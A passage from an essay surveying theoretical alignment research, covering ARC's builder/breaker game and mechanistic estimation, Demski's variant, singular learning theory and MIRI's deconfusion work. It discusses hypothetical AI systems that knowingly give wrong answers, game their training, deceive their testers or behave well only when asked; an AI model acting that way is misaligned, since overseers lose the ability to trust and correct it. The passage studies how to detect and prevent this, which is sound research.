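The breaker wins only with a case in which the AI understands the question, gives an answer that is clearly wrong, and knows that it is wrong. Swapping the diamond for a fake qualifies, but replacing its carbon atoms one by one over many years does not, because people could reasonably disagree about whether it was still the same diamond. This rule lets the players avoid defining "knowledge", at least until somebody finds a proposal that fails only in doubtful cases.

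Success would have meant a training method, specified precisely enough to test, for which nobody could find such a counterexample. The method also had to use only a little more computation than training the AI without it. The alternative was a single test case on which every algorithm they could think of failed, and which made them doubt that the problem was solvable. Christiano gave perhaps a 50 percent chance that a worst-case solution existed, and a 25 percent chance of major progress within a year.

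### Why aim at the worst case

Christiano and colleagues may reject a proposal even if it would probably work, because they share Kosoy's worry that good results on weaker systems may not last. For example, a method that relies on people spotting an AI's tricks could fail soon after AI passes human level, before anyone has time to invent a replacement. An algorithm that works whatever the network has learned would remove the need to predict when such a failure will happen.

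Worst-case reasoning is also fast. It is usually easier to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to work out what it will do in practice, and the players can use very simple imaginary networks because the algorithm is supposed to work on those too. ARC says it can rule out most algorithms on paper. In the vault example, no one had to train a network to refute the first proposal, and the objection applied to every version that relied on the same labels.

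Adam Shimi doubted the claim about speed. He argued that finding one failure is quick, but accepting an algorithm means ruling out all plausible failures, which would seem to require understanding how it behaves. Christiano replied that the work stays fast as long as the algorithms keep failing, which he expected to continue for a while. If they stopped failing, he would try to explain why no failure story could exist, and that explanation might become a strong argument for safety. His work would then look much more like Kosoy's.

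Shimi also saw a resemblance to distributed computing, which studies how separate computers can cooperate. Nancy Lynch, who proved many impossibility results in that field, said that she and her colleagues would alternate between looking for an algorithm and trying to prove that none exists, switching whenever they got stuck. Working only on the impossibility proof was unwise, since somebody might find an algorithm. Similarly, when Christiano runs out of algorithms, he tries to combine his failure stories into one account of why alignment might be impossible. He would count such an account as a second kind of victory, because it would show which assumptions about the world any solution needs.

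The two games end differently, though. In a standard problem in distributed computing, two generals must attack together or not at all, and they communicate by messengers whom the enemy may capture. Suppose some plan guarantees a joint attack using as few messages as possible. If the enemy captures the last messenger, the sender can't tell and attacks anyway, so the other general must attack without the message. The last message was therefore unnecessary, which contradicts the assumption that the plan used as few as possible. No such plan exists unless the generals agreed everything beforehand. A failure story in alignment defeats one proposal or a family of them, but it can't prove that every proposal fails, and a long run of failed attempts to find such a story can't prove that a proposal works.

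### Bridges, real networks and untested ideas

Christiano thinks it is more reasonable to expect worst-case safety from software than from bridges. Engineers build good bridges even though none survives every conceivable load, and he said that if someone asked him for one that stands even in the worst case, he would wonder why that should be possible. But he thinks opening a compressed file should not let it record everything you type and send it to a stranger, and that programmers should be able to prevent this without knowing any deep facts about compression. Likewise, if he wrote a program and it began searching for ingenious ways to kill him, he would conclude that he had made an avoidable mistake.

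A commenter objected that we should expect this kind of failure by default, and that nobody can yet sketch an AI equivalent of a bridge that stays up. Christiano agreed that failure is the default in some sense, as it is for insecure software, but thought it could still be avoidable. I find the comparison with software only moderately reassuring, because programmers can say exactly what the file must not do and can read the code that opens it, whereas nobody writes the rules a neural network learns. Christiano listed feasibility among his biggest concerns about the method, and put the chance of finding an algorithm with no plausible failure story at 25 to 50 percent.

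A different objection is that real networks may be easier to align than the imaginary ones. A problem can be hard in general but easy in the cases that arise. For example, nobody knows a fast method that always finds the shortest route through a set of cities, but the route is easy to find if the cities all lie along one road. ARC concedes that its method may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic models. The networks in the failure stories are unrealistic, since they deduce things from axioms or simulate physics.

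Christiano replied that powerful networks will probably do some reasoning of these kinds, among much else, and that he had seen no alignment scheme that works *because* a network is messy. A messier network is more likely to have some part that people can understand, but less likely to be understandable in every part. This is a good reason to start with simple cases, but it doesn't show that trained networks lack helpful regularities. A researcher who discards every idea that fails on an imaginary network is unlikely to find such regularities.

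Many machine-learning researchers also complained that the players never test anything. Christiano and colleagues shared much of this worry about theory in general. They thought it very hard to make progress without something like experiment or proof, and claimed that their game serves a similar purpose. The players only work with proposals and counterexamples that they believe they could make precise, and if they try and can't, they treat that as a failure to learn from. Christiano also wanted theory and experiments to proceed in parallel, because he thought there was perhaps a 50 percent chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and that only experiments mattered. Even a good algorithm might cost 1.01 times as much as an unsafe one or 101 times as much, and researchers could only find out which by measuring.

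This answers the charge that he ignores experiments. But the game's feedback is narrower than an experiment's, because it comes from what the players can imagine. They can learn that the opening proposal for the vault could produce a human simulator, but not whether this would happen in one training run in two or one in a million.

### Demski: how likely is the story?

Abram Demski, an agent-foundations researcher, keeps the builder and the breaker but lets them consider probability. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, he gives the example of a builder whose argument needs at least one of several coins to land heads. The breaker objects that they could all land tails. This objection would defeat the builder under the worst-case rule, but Demski has the players calculate how likely it is. With ten fair coins the chance is one in 1,024, which may be far too high if the result is a catastrophe.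 With billions of coins, the chance is small enough to ignore.

The breaker can still win with an improbable story if it suggests many others. A hundred independent ways to fail, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance, give the plan a nearly 10 percent chance of failing. The builder therefore has to state each assumption and argue that it is probable enough. Demski wants as few assumptions as possible, since each one is another way for the plan to fail.

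He also regards the game as cooperative. A breaker who thinks a whole plan is doomed should find a counterexample that rules out as many similar plans as possible. If the breaker can find only a minor technical flaw, that is a good sign, because it suggests that the rough plan makes sense and now needs to be stated more exactly. The game would then move gradually from plain English towards mathematics, and the players would learn which concepts to clarify by noticing which words kept causing trouble, such as "agent" and "optimization".

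Demski's rule is more reasonable than the original for anyone who has to choose between imperfect plans, but it requires probabilities. Nobody knows the probability that a future network will reason in some particular way, and much of the appeal of worst-case argument was that it didn't require estimating such probabilities.

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, thought that even this version could mislead people. Suppose developers take a network that has learned by imitating people, and reward it for approaching diamonds. A breaker says it might come to value the reward itself and manipulate whatever produces it. Turner had often seen people conclude from such objections that simple training won't work, and move on to complicated schemes that avoid the imagined danger. After several rounds, they are exploring a tiny, contorted part of the possible solutions. He would rather ask which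 training conditions lead the network to value diamonds and which to value reward, and he thought experiments today could do much to answer that.

Demski replied that the builder can answer the breaker with an argument or an experiment, so players who treat every counterexample as fatal are playing badly. Turner agreed that he had been criticizing the game as he had seen people play it. They still disagreed about experiments. Demski doubted that observations of today's networks would carry over to much more capable ones, and compared relying on them to judging the land beyond a hill by looking only at the near side.

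### ARC's move towards the average case

Much of ARC's work now concerns the average case, according to the 2026 overview by one of its researchers. The aim is to produce estimates of a network's behavior that are at least as accurate as those from random testing, on average over random networks of a given design. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* does this for simple, untrained networks with random weights. For wide networks, its estimates of the average output beat random testing. Under this standard, an estimator can be badly wrong about a few networks and still succeed, whereas in the 2021 vault game one bad case was enough to reject a proposal.

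ARC still studies the worst case. Its main conjecture from 2025 covers every possible setting of a network's parameters and averages only over randomly chosen questions about that network. ARC's researchers hope to connect the worst case to the average case by describing an unusual network as a typical product of some other process. They also still want estimates that hold up against a network that is trying to fool them. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton of ARC says they are interested in failures rarer than one in a billion because a change in the inputs can make such failures much more common, so studying them is a way to study worst-case behaviour.

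Christiano's emphasis has changed too. In *Returning to ARC*, he says that he underrated scientific understanding in 2016 and that it should now make up the large majority of alignment work. He still values ARC's approach because it would probably work even if competitive training always produced models that game their training. But he now calls the agenda a "specific and falsifiable technical bet", and thinks that if it is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months. In the vault report, Christiano and colleagues also hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022. But they would have accepted either progress towards a solution or a clearer sense of why the problem is hard, so it is difficult to see what result would have counted against them.

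## The case for estimates in the manner of physicists

Physicists can estimate how quickly a gas spreads through a room without following every molecule. They assume that the molecules' movements are unrelated, calculate what follows, and compare the answer with measurements. ARC takes much the same approach to neural networks in its present programme, which Christiano calls a falsifiable bet.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, give an example with 15 balls on a frictionless pool table. The balls start at random places on the left half, each moving at one metre per second in a random direction, and the problem is to estimate the probability that most of them are on the left half 20 seconds later. Each ball has two numbers for its position and two for its velocity, so an exact answer would require tracking how 60 numbers vary together, which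 is infeasible. If we treat the balls as independent, we only need to track the four numbers of one typical ball. After 20 seconds that ball is almost equally likely to be on either half, so the answer is very close to 50 percent. The same calculation would work for 10²⁰ gas molecules, which nobody could simulate.

Proving that this estimate is accurate would be much harder, because a proof has to account for every pattern that the assumption ignores. For example, if all the balls start moving almost straight up and down the table, they may never collide and never leave the left half. Christiano and colleagues also mention that the estimate would be completely wrong for a physical system that gives rise to life. They could not see how to rule that out in general, even for a very large pool table.

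### Why the arguments stay open to revision

The assumption about the balls is a case of the presumption of independence. If we know the probabilities of two events A and B but nothing about how one bears on the other, we provisionally take

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

and revise this when somebody points out a connection. For quantities, the rule is E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y].

Such revisions have already changed the estimate of one pair of twin primes for every 190 numbers near a million. If n is an odd prime, n + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. The prime 3 lowers the estimate. If n is not a multiple of 3, the chance that n + 2 is not a multiple of 3 either is one half, compared with two thirds for a random number, so we multiply the estimate by 3/4. The prime 5 contributes a factor of 15/16, and larger primes contribute factors ever closer to 1. Together the corrections raise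 the estimate by about 30 percent, to roughly one pair for every 145 numbers. This seems to agree with actual counts, but as of 2022 no proof had ruled out a further correction.

An estimate like this can be wrong by chance, as when a stretch of numbers expected to contain about one pair contains none. It can also be wrong because everyone has overlooked a connection, which the calculation makes no allowance for. The argument for infinitely many pairs of primes one apart ignores the fact that one of any two consecutive numbers is even, and it gives its false conclusion a probability of 1. This is a serious limitation for safety work, since an estimated catastrophe rate of 10⁻¹⁸ would also make no allowance for an overlooked connection.

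Christiano and colleagues accept the limitation because they think the alternative is often no answer at all. They looked at a random sample of Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and guessed that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than three quarters of the conjectures, though they warn against taking the figure too seriously. They doubt there is any reason to expect proofs of even very simple properties of very small neural networks. Interpretability researchers instead study a network's internals until they understand what it does, but some networks may work in ways that people can't understand. A formal heuristic argument could be as long and unreadable as the network, provided a machine can process it.

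They make this exact by defining a *heuristic estimator*, by analogy with a program that checks proofs. A proof checker gives no verdict on a claim until it receives a valid proof, whereas an estimator always returns its best guess given the arguments it has received. It has to accept several arguments at once, because some may support a claim and others count against it. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have. For example, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates of the terms, and receiving the same argument twice should not change an estimate. They knew of no estimator with all six properties. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) still called the estimator hypothetical, and argued that it should also be unable to predict its own errors, because it should already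 have raised any estimate that an argument gives it reason to think is too low.

The list doesn't require every valid argument to improve the estimate, though we might expect it to. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the estimate of their sum is 0. If someone proves that A is +1, the estimate rises to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so a correct proof has made the estimate worse. In a long sum, a dishonest adviser could push the estimate far from the truth by revealing only the positive terms. An opposing adviser who reveals negative terms doesn't always fix this. If a third of the terms are +2 and the rest are −1, each term the first adviser reveals moves the estimate twice as far as each term the second reveals.

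Proofs don't have this weakness, since they are just as valid when an adversary supplies them. Christiano and colleagues hoped that only badly behaved quantities cause the problem, and wrote that if it were more general, it would call the whole project into question.

### A sum over a billion numbers

ARC's 2026 overview has an example that shows how such an estimate differs from ordinary sampling. The Liouville function λ(i) is +1 if i has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, counting repeats. So λ(10) is +1, because 10 = 2 × 5, and λ(12) is −1, because 12 = 2 × 2 × 3. The task is to estimate the average of λ over the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, which is 1,073,741,824:

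S = (λ(1) + λ(2) + … + λ(2³⁰)) / 2³⁰

Suppose we calculate λ for 1,000 numbers chosen at random, and get +1 for 520 of them and −1 for 480. The values sum to 40. To estimate the average by sampling, we divide that sum by the number of values we calculated, which gives 40/1,000 = 0.04. In doing so, we assume that the other billion numbers resemble the thousand we checked.

The mechanistic estimator starts from the presumption that +1 and −1 are equally common and that the values at different numbers are independent. Its estimate is 0 before we calculate any values. The thousand values then add 40 to the total, and the estimated contribution of the remaining numbers is still 0, so its answer is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. The two methods use the same data and differ only in what they divide by.

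In this case the mechanistic answer is probably much better. With 1,000 samples, the typical sampling error is about 1/√1,000, or 0.03. If the signs behave like coin flips, their total is typically about √(2³⁰) = 32,768 away from zero, so the mechanistic estimate of zero for their average is typically off by about 0.00003. Sampling would need about a billion samples to do as well, as many as there are numbers to average.

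When the presumptions are wrong, the mechanistic estimator can be very inaccurate. In its post on competing with sampling, ARC imagines a program that takes n binary digits as input. A crude argument suggests that its average output is 0, but it outputs 1 on each of the hundred inputs that someone tries. Sampling gives an average of 1. The mechanistic estimator gives 100/2ⁿ, which is close to 0 for large n. If the program always outputs 1, ARC believes that there is a short explanation for this, and that the estimator should return 1 only once it has that explanation.

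Refusing to assume that the values you haven't calculated resemble the ones you have would be foolish in an opinion poll. ARC wants the estimator to refuse because training has selected a network's parameters for looking good to the people who test it, and possibly for fooling them. ARC accepts sampling as a way to estimate the proportion of users who ask for homework help, because that proportion hasn't been selected to fool anyone. The estimator may also choose at random which values to calculate, as long as it doesn't assume that the others are similar.

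Mathematicians have proved the first presumption. That +1 and −1 are equally common in the long run is equivalent to the prime number theorem of 1896. ARC's overview describes the second presumption, independence, as unproven, but says that it would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of that hypothesis, found with the AI model Claude, in November 2026. The community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). But the Riemann hypothesis is a statement about the size of the sum. It implies that for every ε > 0 there is a constant C with

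|λ(1) + λ(2) + … + λ(N)| ≤ C × N^(1/2 + ε)

so the sum cannot grow much faster than a sum of coin flips would.

A small sum doesn't imply that the terms are independent. The sequence +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on has a sum that never exceeds 1, yet each term determines the next. Sarvadaman Chowla conjectured in 1965 that the Liouville function has no such pattern, so that products like λ(n) × λ(n + 1) also average out to zero. Terence Tao proved a weaker version for pairs in 2015, using a weighted average. The Riemann hypothesis is not known to imply the full conjecture. This hardly matters for ARC's example, because the average S depends only on the sum, but it would matter if someone asked how often λ has the same sign at two neighbouring numbers. ARC claims that if independence fails, some argument would explain the failure and correct the estimate, not that anyone will prove independence.

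### When the presumption fails

Fermat's last theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is larger than 2. Christiano and colleagues ask what the presumption of independence would have predicted. Take n = 4, and let a be at least as large as b. Then c⁴ must lie between a⁴ and 2a⁴. That range contains a numbers of the form a⁴ + b⁴ and about 0.19a fourth powers. If the two sets are unrelated, the expected number of matches is

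a × 0.19a / a⁴ = 0.19/a²

which shrinks so quickly that the total over all values of a stays small. After rounding to whole numbers of fourth powers, the chance of any solution comes to 2.8 percent.

They then revise it. Checking a = 6 by hand finds no solution, which lowers the chance to 2.3 percent. Multiplying a, b and c by the same number turns one solution into another, so they count only solutions without a common factor, which lowers the chance to 1.4 percent. Two corrections for how fourth powers are spread raise it to 1.7 and then 2.2 percent. A modest number of further checks lowers it to about 0.01 percent. This estimate isn't a proof, but it correctly suggests that there are no solutions.

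For cubes the same reasoning gives a wrong answer. The expected number of matches is about 0.26/a, and the total over all a grows without limit, so the argument predicts a solution with probability 1. There should be about three with numbers up to a million, but there are none, which would happen by chance about 5 percent of the time. The actual reason is a formula that turns any solution into a larger one. Analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions there are none at all, and the estimated probability drops from 1 to 0.

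Christiano and colleagues regard this case as unusual. Euler's conjecture of 1769 also implied that three fourth powers never add up to a fourth power. The heuristic argument predicts infinitely many solutions, very thinly spread. Noam Elkies proved Euler wrong in 1988. The smallest counterexample is 95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

A more surprising failure concerned primes in short intervals. In 1936 Harald Cramér proposed treating the primes as a random set that contains each number x with probability 1/ln x, independently of the others. Near a million, ln x is about 13.8, so an interval of length (ln x)³, or about 2,600 numbers, should contain about 190 primes. In Cramér's model, the percentage error in such predictions tends to zero as x grows. Helmut Maier proved in 1985 that this is false for the actual primes. For intervals whose length is any fixed power of ln x, however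 large, the prime count exceeds the prediction by at least some fixed percentage in infinitely many intervals and falls short by at least some fixed percentage in infinitely many others.

The cause is again a connection that the model leaves out. A prime cannot be a multiple of a smaller prime such as 2, 3 or 5, and the numbers left after striking out those multiples are not spread quite evenly over short intervals. Andrew Granville later revised the model by striking out the multiples of small primes first and treating only the rest as random. Mathematicians still use Cramér's model for what they call global questions. Christiano and colleagues complain that people decide informally which questions are global, and they want an estimator that would determine this itself.

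### Coincidences and their reasons

In each of these failures, somebody eventually found a reason. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that whenever an apparently outrageous coincidence occurs in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11 percent of the digits of π were 3s, instead of the expected 10 percent, Gowers would expect an explanation to exist, even if it were not a proof. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns his proposal into a precise conjecture about circuits.

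The circuits take 3n binary digits as input and produce 3n digits as output. They are reversible, so different inputs always give different outputs. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit pairs inputs with outputs at random, each of these has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we expect about a thousand to do so. The chance that none do is roughly e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Yet some circuits do have this property, such as one that flips every digit and so turns final zeros into ones.

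ARC conjectures that there is a fast program for checking whether circuits have the property. For every circuit that has it, some reasonably short string of advice should make the program accept. For 99 percent of random circuits, no advice should. The advice serves as a heuristic argument rather than a proof, because the program may occasionally accept a circuit that lacks the property. If 99 percent became 100 percent, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists think is false. NP = coNP implies that every logical puzzle with no solution has a short proof that it has none.

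ARC discarded earlier versions of the conjecture. In one, the coincidence was a circuit that always outputs 1, but a checker could ignore the advice and try a few random inputs. That would have made the conjecture true without showing that explanations exist. This process of testing and discarding versions resembles Christiano's earlier worst-case game, except that the players are now trying to break a definition.

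The conjecture also fits badly with the theorem standard. ARC suspects that if it is true, nobody can prove it from the usual axioms of mathematics, because a proof would have to rule out the extremely small chance that some circuit has the property by luck. ARC could still find a checker that probably works. A disproof would also matter, since ARC says it might then lose faith that neural networks have the kind of explanations it wants, and change direction. So people can refute the conjecture but perhaps never prove it, which makes it more like a law in physics than a claim in mathematics.

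### Matching random testing

The no-coincidence conjecture gives a reason to think explanations exist, and ARC's matching sampling principle adds a standard for how accurate an estimate they should allow. Suppose we have time to run a network on 1/ε² random inputs. The average of the outputs then has an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. According to the principle, a mechanistic estimator with a suitable explanation can do at least as well in comparable time. The explanation can be about as long as the list of the network's parameters.

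In ARC's first version, the explanation could cheat by simply containing the answer. The present version therefore has the estimator answer questions drawn at random:

average over c of (estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × average over c of the variance

where c is the question. There are too many possible questions for the explanation to list every answer.

A circuit that takes 100 binary digits as input illustrates why ARC believes this. A crude argument gives an estimate that the circuit outputs 1 half the time, but it actually does so 49 percent of the time. About 10,000 random tests would reveal the difference. If the difference is too large to be luck, it must have a cause. Perhaps only the first ten digits affect the output, and by accident the circuit outputs 1 on 49 percent of their 1,024 combinations. Once the estimator is told that the other 90 digits don't matter, it can try all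 1,024 combinations and get the exact answer with about a tenth of the work. If it has time for only 512, it can try those and assume that the rest split evenly between 0 and 1, which is only slightly better than sampling. ARC therefore claims only that the estimator can match sampling in general, though it expects much better results on trained networks, which have more structure.

A good explanation is useful only if someone can find it, so ARC has a second version in which another algorithm monitors the training and builds the explanation along the way, taking about as long as the training itself. This would roughly double the cost of training, but ARC considers the extra cost small if it avoids a catastrophe.

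A mechanistic estimate isn't necessarily a good one. ARC's *AlgZoo* gives the example of a model that has to choose among ten numbers. An estimate that it is right 10 percent of the time, made without looking at the model, is mechanistic but very crude. Comparing mechanistic estimates with sampling gives ARC a benchmark, which it says it lacked before 2025.

The best result so far concerns networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that estimates such a network's average output over random inputs without running the network. Each layer of the network mixes the numbers it receives according to the weights, then applies a simple function to each result, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The algorithm starts from the known distribution of the inputs and summarizes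 the distribution at each layer in turn. The summary consists of averages, correlations between pairs of neurons, and higher-order *cumulants*, which measure how far the distribution is from a bell curve. The algorithm stops at some order K and treats most of the higher cumulants as zero.

Wu and colleagues proved that this works for networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial functions at each layer. To reach a squared error of about ε² on a network of width n, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while their best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², provided the required error is small enough. Their algorithm is therefore faster on sufficiently wide networks, but the theorem does not give the width required.

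Their experiments suggest that 256 neurons per layer can be enough. In networks with two hidden layers, the best versions of the algorithm had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling for the same amount of arithmetic. With four hidden layers, they had 10 to 100 times less. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons don't measure running time, most of which the current code spends on minor operations, though Wu and colleagues expect that more programming would fix this.

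A simple version of the algorithm makes errors that don't shrink as the network gets wider, because a neuron's correlations with itself are much larger than its correlations with other neurons. The theoretical analysis showed which two adjustments would fix this. When Wu and colleagues removed them, the error no longer shrank with width, as predicted.

The algorithm is also good at estimating the probability of rare events, which matter most for safety. Using about as much arithmetic as running 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30 percent. An event that rare would usually not occur in that many samples, and sampling would be less accurate than guessing zero. Wu and colleagues hope developers could eventually train a network against such estimates, so that it learns to avoid a disaster that never happened during training.

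But alignment needs estimates for trained networks, not random ones. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the method worked slightly less well than ordinary training, perhaps because the guarantees no longer hold once training changes the weights. In earlier tests on small trained language models, according to the summary of Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation*, methods that looked inside the models beat plain sampling but lost to more sophisticated methods that treated the models as black boxes. ARC then moved to simpler networks. Its result for random networks is impressive and meets both the theorem standard and ARC's own. But ARC has made much less progress on the harder half of the problem, which is dealing with the structure that training puts into a network.

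### What ARC cannot yet define

ARC's overview does not define "mechanistic" and explains it mainly by describing what it rules out. For example, it rules out concluding that two neurons are correlated in general because they were correlated on 100 inputs. It also rules out building a very complicated object from the network, testing it 100 times, and trusting the average. The author admits that this explanation will not give readers a complete sense of the concept.

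The idea of "structure" is even less developed. ARC has no list of the kinds of structure that training can produce, no good way to write them down, and no complete account of what an estimator should do with them. Its best guess is that structure is related to compression, since an unusual network should have a shorter description than a random one. ARC says in the overview that it doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure to find one it does understand would be a "huge red flag". ARC also hopes to detect when a network gives a good answer for the wrong reasons, for instance because someone has tampered with the cameras, but no one has managed to state this as an exact conjecture.

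*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025) raises some of these problems. David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of its plans, though he thought they might produce a useful practical technique. ARC recommends his posts. He warns that he never fully understood Christiano's and Mark Xu's thinking and may misrepresent it. His incomplete understanding is itself a bad sign for a standard that relies so much on a shared sense of which arguments are valid.

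His main objection is that some facts about a network have no explanation. A language model writes "Obama" after "Barack" because that is the name, and an estimator has to treat this as a brute fact about the world. But if brute facts are allowed, "this model always behaves nicely when we ask it to" might also count as one, and the estimator could then miss a deceptive model. ARC would need a way to tell the two cases apart, and Matolcsi didn't see one. He also saw no solution to what he calls capacity allocation, the problem of choosing which facts to cover in an explanation of limited size. A commenter on the post added that the explanation might leave out deception in particular, since deception need not help the model perform its task.

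An ARC researcher replied in 2026 that the plan had changed. When Matolcsi wrote, ARC expected to treat some logical facts as brute facts too, such as the rule of thumb that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. It now aims to explain everything about a purely computational system. For example, an estimator should be able to work out how much losing a queen lowers a chess program's chances against a given opponent, more accurately than by playing a batch of games. Only facts about data from the outside world would count as brute, and the estimator would favor simple ones, such as "Obama follows Barack", over ones like "this model always behaves nicely", which is about as complicated as the model itself.

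The researcher also thinks capacity allocation is no longer needed. A network with a trillion parameters would get one explanation about as large as the network itself, and the estimator would handle unimportant details by calculating for longer.

This answers Matolcsi in principle, but it requires a much more ambitious claim. The researcher welcomes that, because if ARC fails to explain a purely computational system, it can no longer say that the behaviour was a brute fact. The separation may not help much with real AI systems, though. In an earlier exchange with Matolcsi, another defender of the agenda had accepted that any realistic application to alignment must involve facts about the outside world, since any model worth worrying about will have learned from real data.

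### Singular learning theory

Other researchers want to borrow more from physics than the habit of assuming independence, and look for laws that relate the conditions of training to its results. The most developed attempt in alignment is *singular learning theory*, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) use it to argue that training can favour a simple but dangerous solution over the one the developers intended.

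They start from the fact that two networks can do equally well on the training data and still work differently inside, so that they behave differently on new inputs. The theory asks which solution learning will prefer. It considers an ideal Bayesian learner, which keeps every possible setting of the parameters in play and gives more weight to those that fit the data. The total weight of a region of similar settings determines its *free energy*. Lower free energy means more weight. After n examples, the free energy is approximately

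F = n × L + λ × log n

where L is the average loss, which measures how badly the best setting in the region fits the data. The number λ, which has nothing to do with Liouville's function, is the *local learning coefficient*. It measures the complexity of the solution by how quickly the loss rises as we move away from the best setting.

Suppose a model has a single parameter w, whose best value is 0. If the loss near 0 grows like w², w has to be within 0.01 of 0 to keep the extra loss below 0.0001, and λ is 1/2. If the loss grows like w⁴, w only has to be within 0.1, and λ is 1/4. The loss in the second case is flatter near its minimum, so more values of w keep the extra loss that low, and it counts as simpler in the theory.

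Suppose that a simple solution has a loss of 0.11 and λ = 10, while a complex one has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 50. With 10,000 examples, the complex solution gains 100 from its better fit but loses about 368 because of its complexity, so the learner overwhelmingly prefers the simple one. With 100,000 examples, the complex solution gains 1,000 and loses about 460, so the learner prefers it instead. The preference switches at roughly 43,000 examples. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider the case where the complex solution is aligned and the simple one is not. Even if developers wrote training data that rewards exactly the behaviour they want, the learner could still prefer the misaligned solution for a long stretch of training.

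The formula is a theorem only for Bayesian learning under certain technical conditions, and it leaves out smaller terms. Developers instead train large networks by gradient descent, which starts from one setting and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the loss. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues say that gradient descent does not necessarily find the settings a Bayesian learner would favour. Their warning about alignment depends on the hypothesis that the settings gradient descent tends to find change during training in roughly the same way as the settings a Bayesian learner favours change as n grows. They support this with experiments in which the theory's quantities have been a useful guide to how structure develops in small language models and other networks.

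This work combines a proof about an idealised learner, an analogy with the real one, and measurements that test the analogy. That is normal in physics, where people apply theorems about ideal gases to real ones and find out by experiment how well they hold. The danger is that readers will treat the analogy as if it were as certain as the theorem. The free energy formula gives no assurance about a trained network beyond what the experiments provide.

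Joar Skalse argued in 2023 that singular learning theory does not explain why neural networks generalise, or do well on data they were not trained on. The objection has force, because the formula implies that a learner will favour flat valleys but not that the solutions in those valleys work on new data. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues write that the link between a network's internal structure and how it generalises still needs mathematical clarification, and in their own example the flat valley holds the dangerous solution. The theory may therefore be more useful for working out what a given set of training data favours than for explaining why deep learning works so well.

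### What a physics of training would have to predict

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues want a mathematical science of alignment because nearly all of today's methods work by changing the training data. They compare AI developers to chemical engineers, who control the ingredients and conditions of a reaction. Developers can predict a large model's average loss quite well from its size and the amount of data, but they can't predict what it will be able to do or how it will behave. To the objection that such a science is unnecessary, they answer that people should not expect a shallow understanding of a powerful and dangerous technology to be enough. To the objection that it is impossible, they answer that a project can be necessary even if it is very hard.

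AISI's research agenda describes what a finished theory might look like. A gas has vast numbers of molecules, but for many purposes we need only its temperature, pressure and volume. A training run adjusts billions of numbers over millions of steps, and AISI asks which few quantities could describe a network in the same way, and whether researchers can write equations for how they change. It suggests the loss and the local learning coefficient as candidates. The equations should predict where a run will end up and whether it will recover from a disturbance such as corrupted data. Jamie Simon's "learning mechanics" is a similar idea. With such a theory, developers might learn that a certain training schedule tends to produce a scheming model, and change the schedule before paying for the run.

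ARC and these researchers would disagree about when to trust the result. These researchers trust a law of training because its predictions keep coming true, which assumes that the next network will resemble the previous ones. ARC's estimators are supposed to avoid that assumption about the network's behaviour. Kosoy's warning about changes of regime applies here too, since a law that fits every network so far could fail for the first one that can deceive its testers. But a good theory can predict a change of regime before anyone has seen it, as the theory of gases can predict when a gas will condense. AISI also asks for this, as a map of the phases that training can enter and the conditions that lead to each. A physics-like theory would be much more convincing for alignment if it had correctly predicted, in a real training run, a change that earlier measurements gave no sign of.

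## The case for clearing up concepts first

A regret bound, a failure story and an estimated catastrophe rate all depend on an earlier decision about what to bound, avoid or estimate. Researchers in the MIRI tradition think this decision is the hardest part of the work. Someone who chooses the wrong concept can spend years proving theorems about it and learn little about AI.

Nate Soares gives "reasoning about the real world" as an example of a concept that still lacks a good definition. Deep Blue and AlphaGo, which beat champions at chess and Go, seem unlikely to take over the world, partly because they reason only about a board. Some dangers seem to arise only when a system reasons about the real world. A proof that all other systems are safe would have to define the concept, and with a bad definition it could be flawless without helping us identify the machines to worry about. One possible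 definition is that the possibilities a system considers must include the world as it actually is. That would class ancient hunter-gatherers as safe, because they reasoned well without knowing that physical equations describe the universe. Another is that the system must have a small internal model of the whole of reality, but then we have to explain why a forest full of spirits counts as one and a chessboard doesn't.

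Finding better concepts is the main work of deconfusion, which aims to let people think about a topic without talking nonsense. Demski (2021) notes in *Deconfusion* that the word can mean either MIRI's branch of alignment research or the same activity in any field. MIRI doesn't expect the results to tell engineers directly how to build an aligned AI, but it wants future developers to have a clear view of the problem. It compares the present to trying to land on the Moon before anyone has invented calculus. Soares warns that developers may not need such concepts to build a very capable AI. Evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything, and training could do something similar.

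### Signs of progress without a theorem

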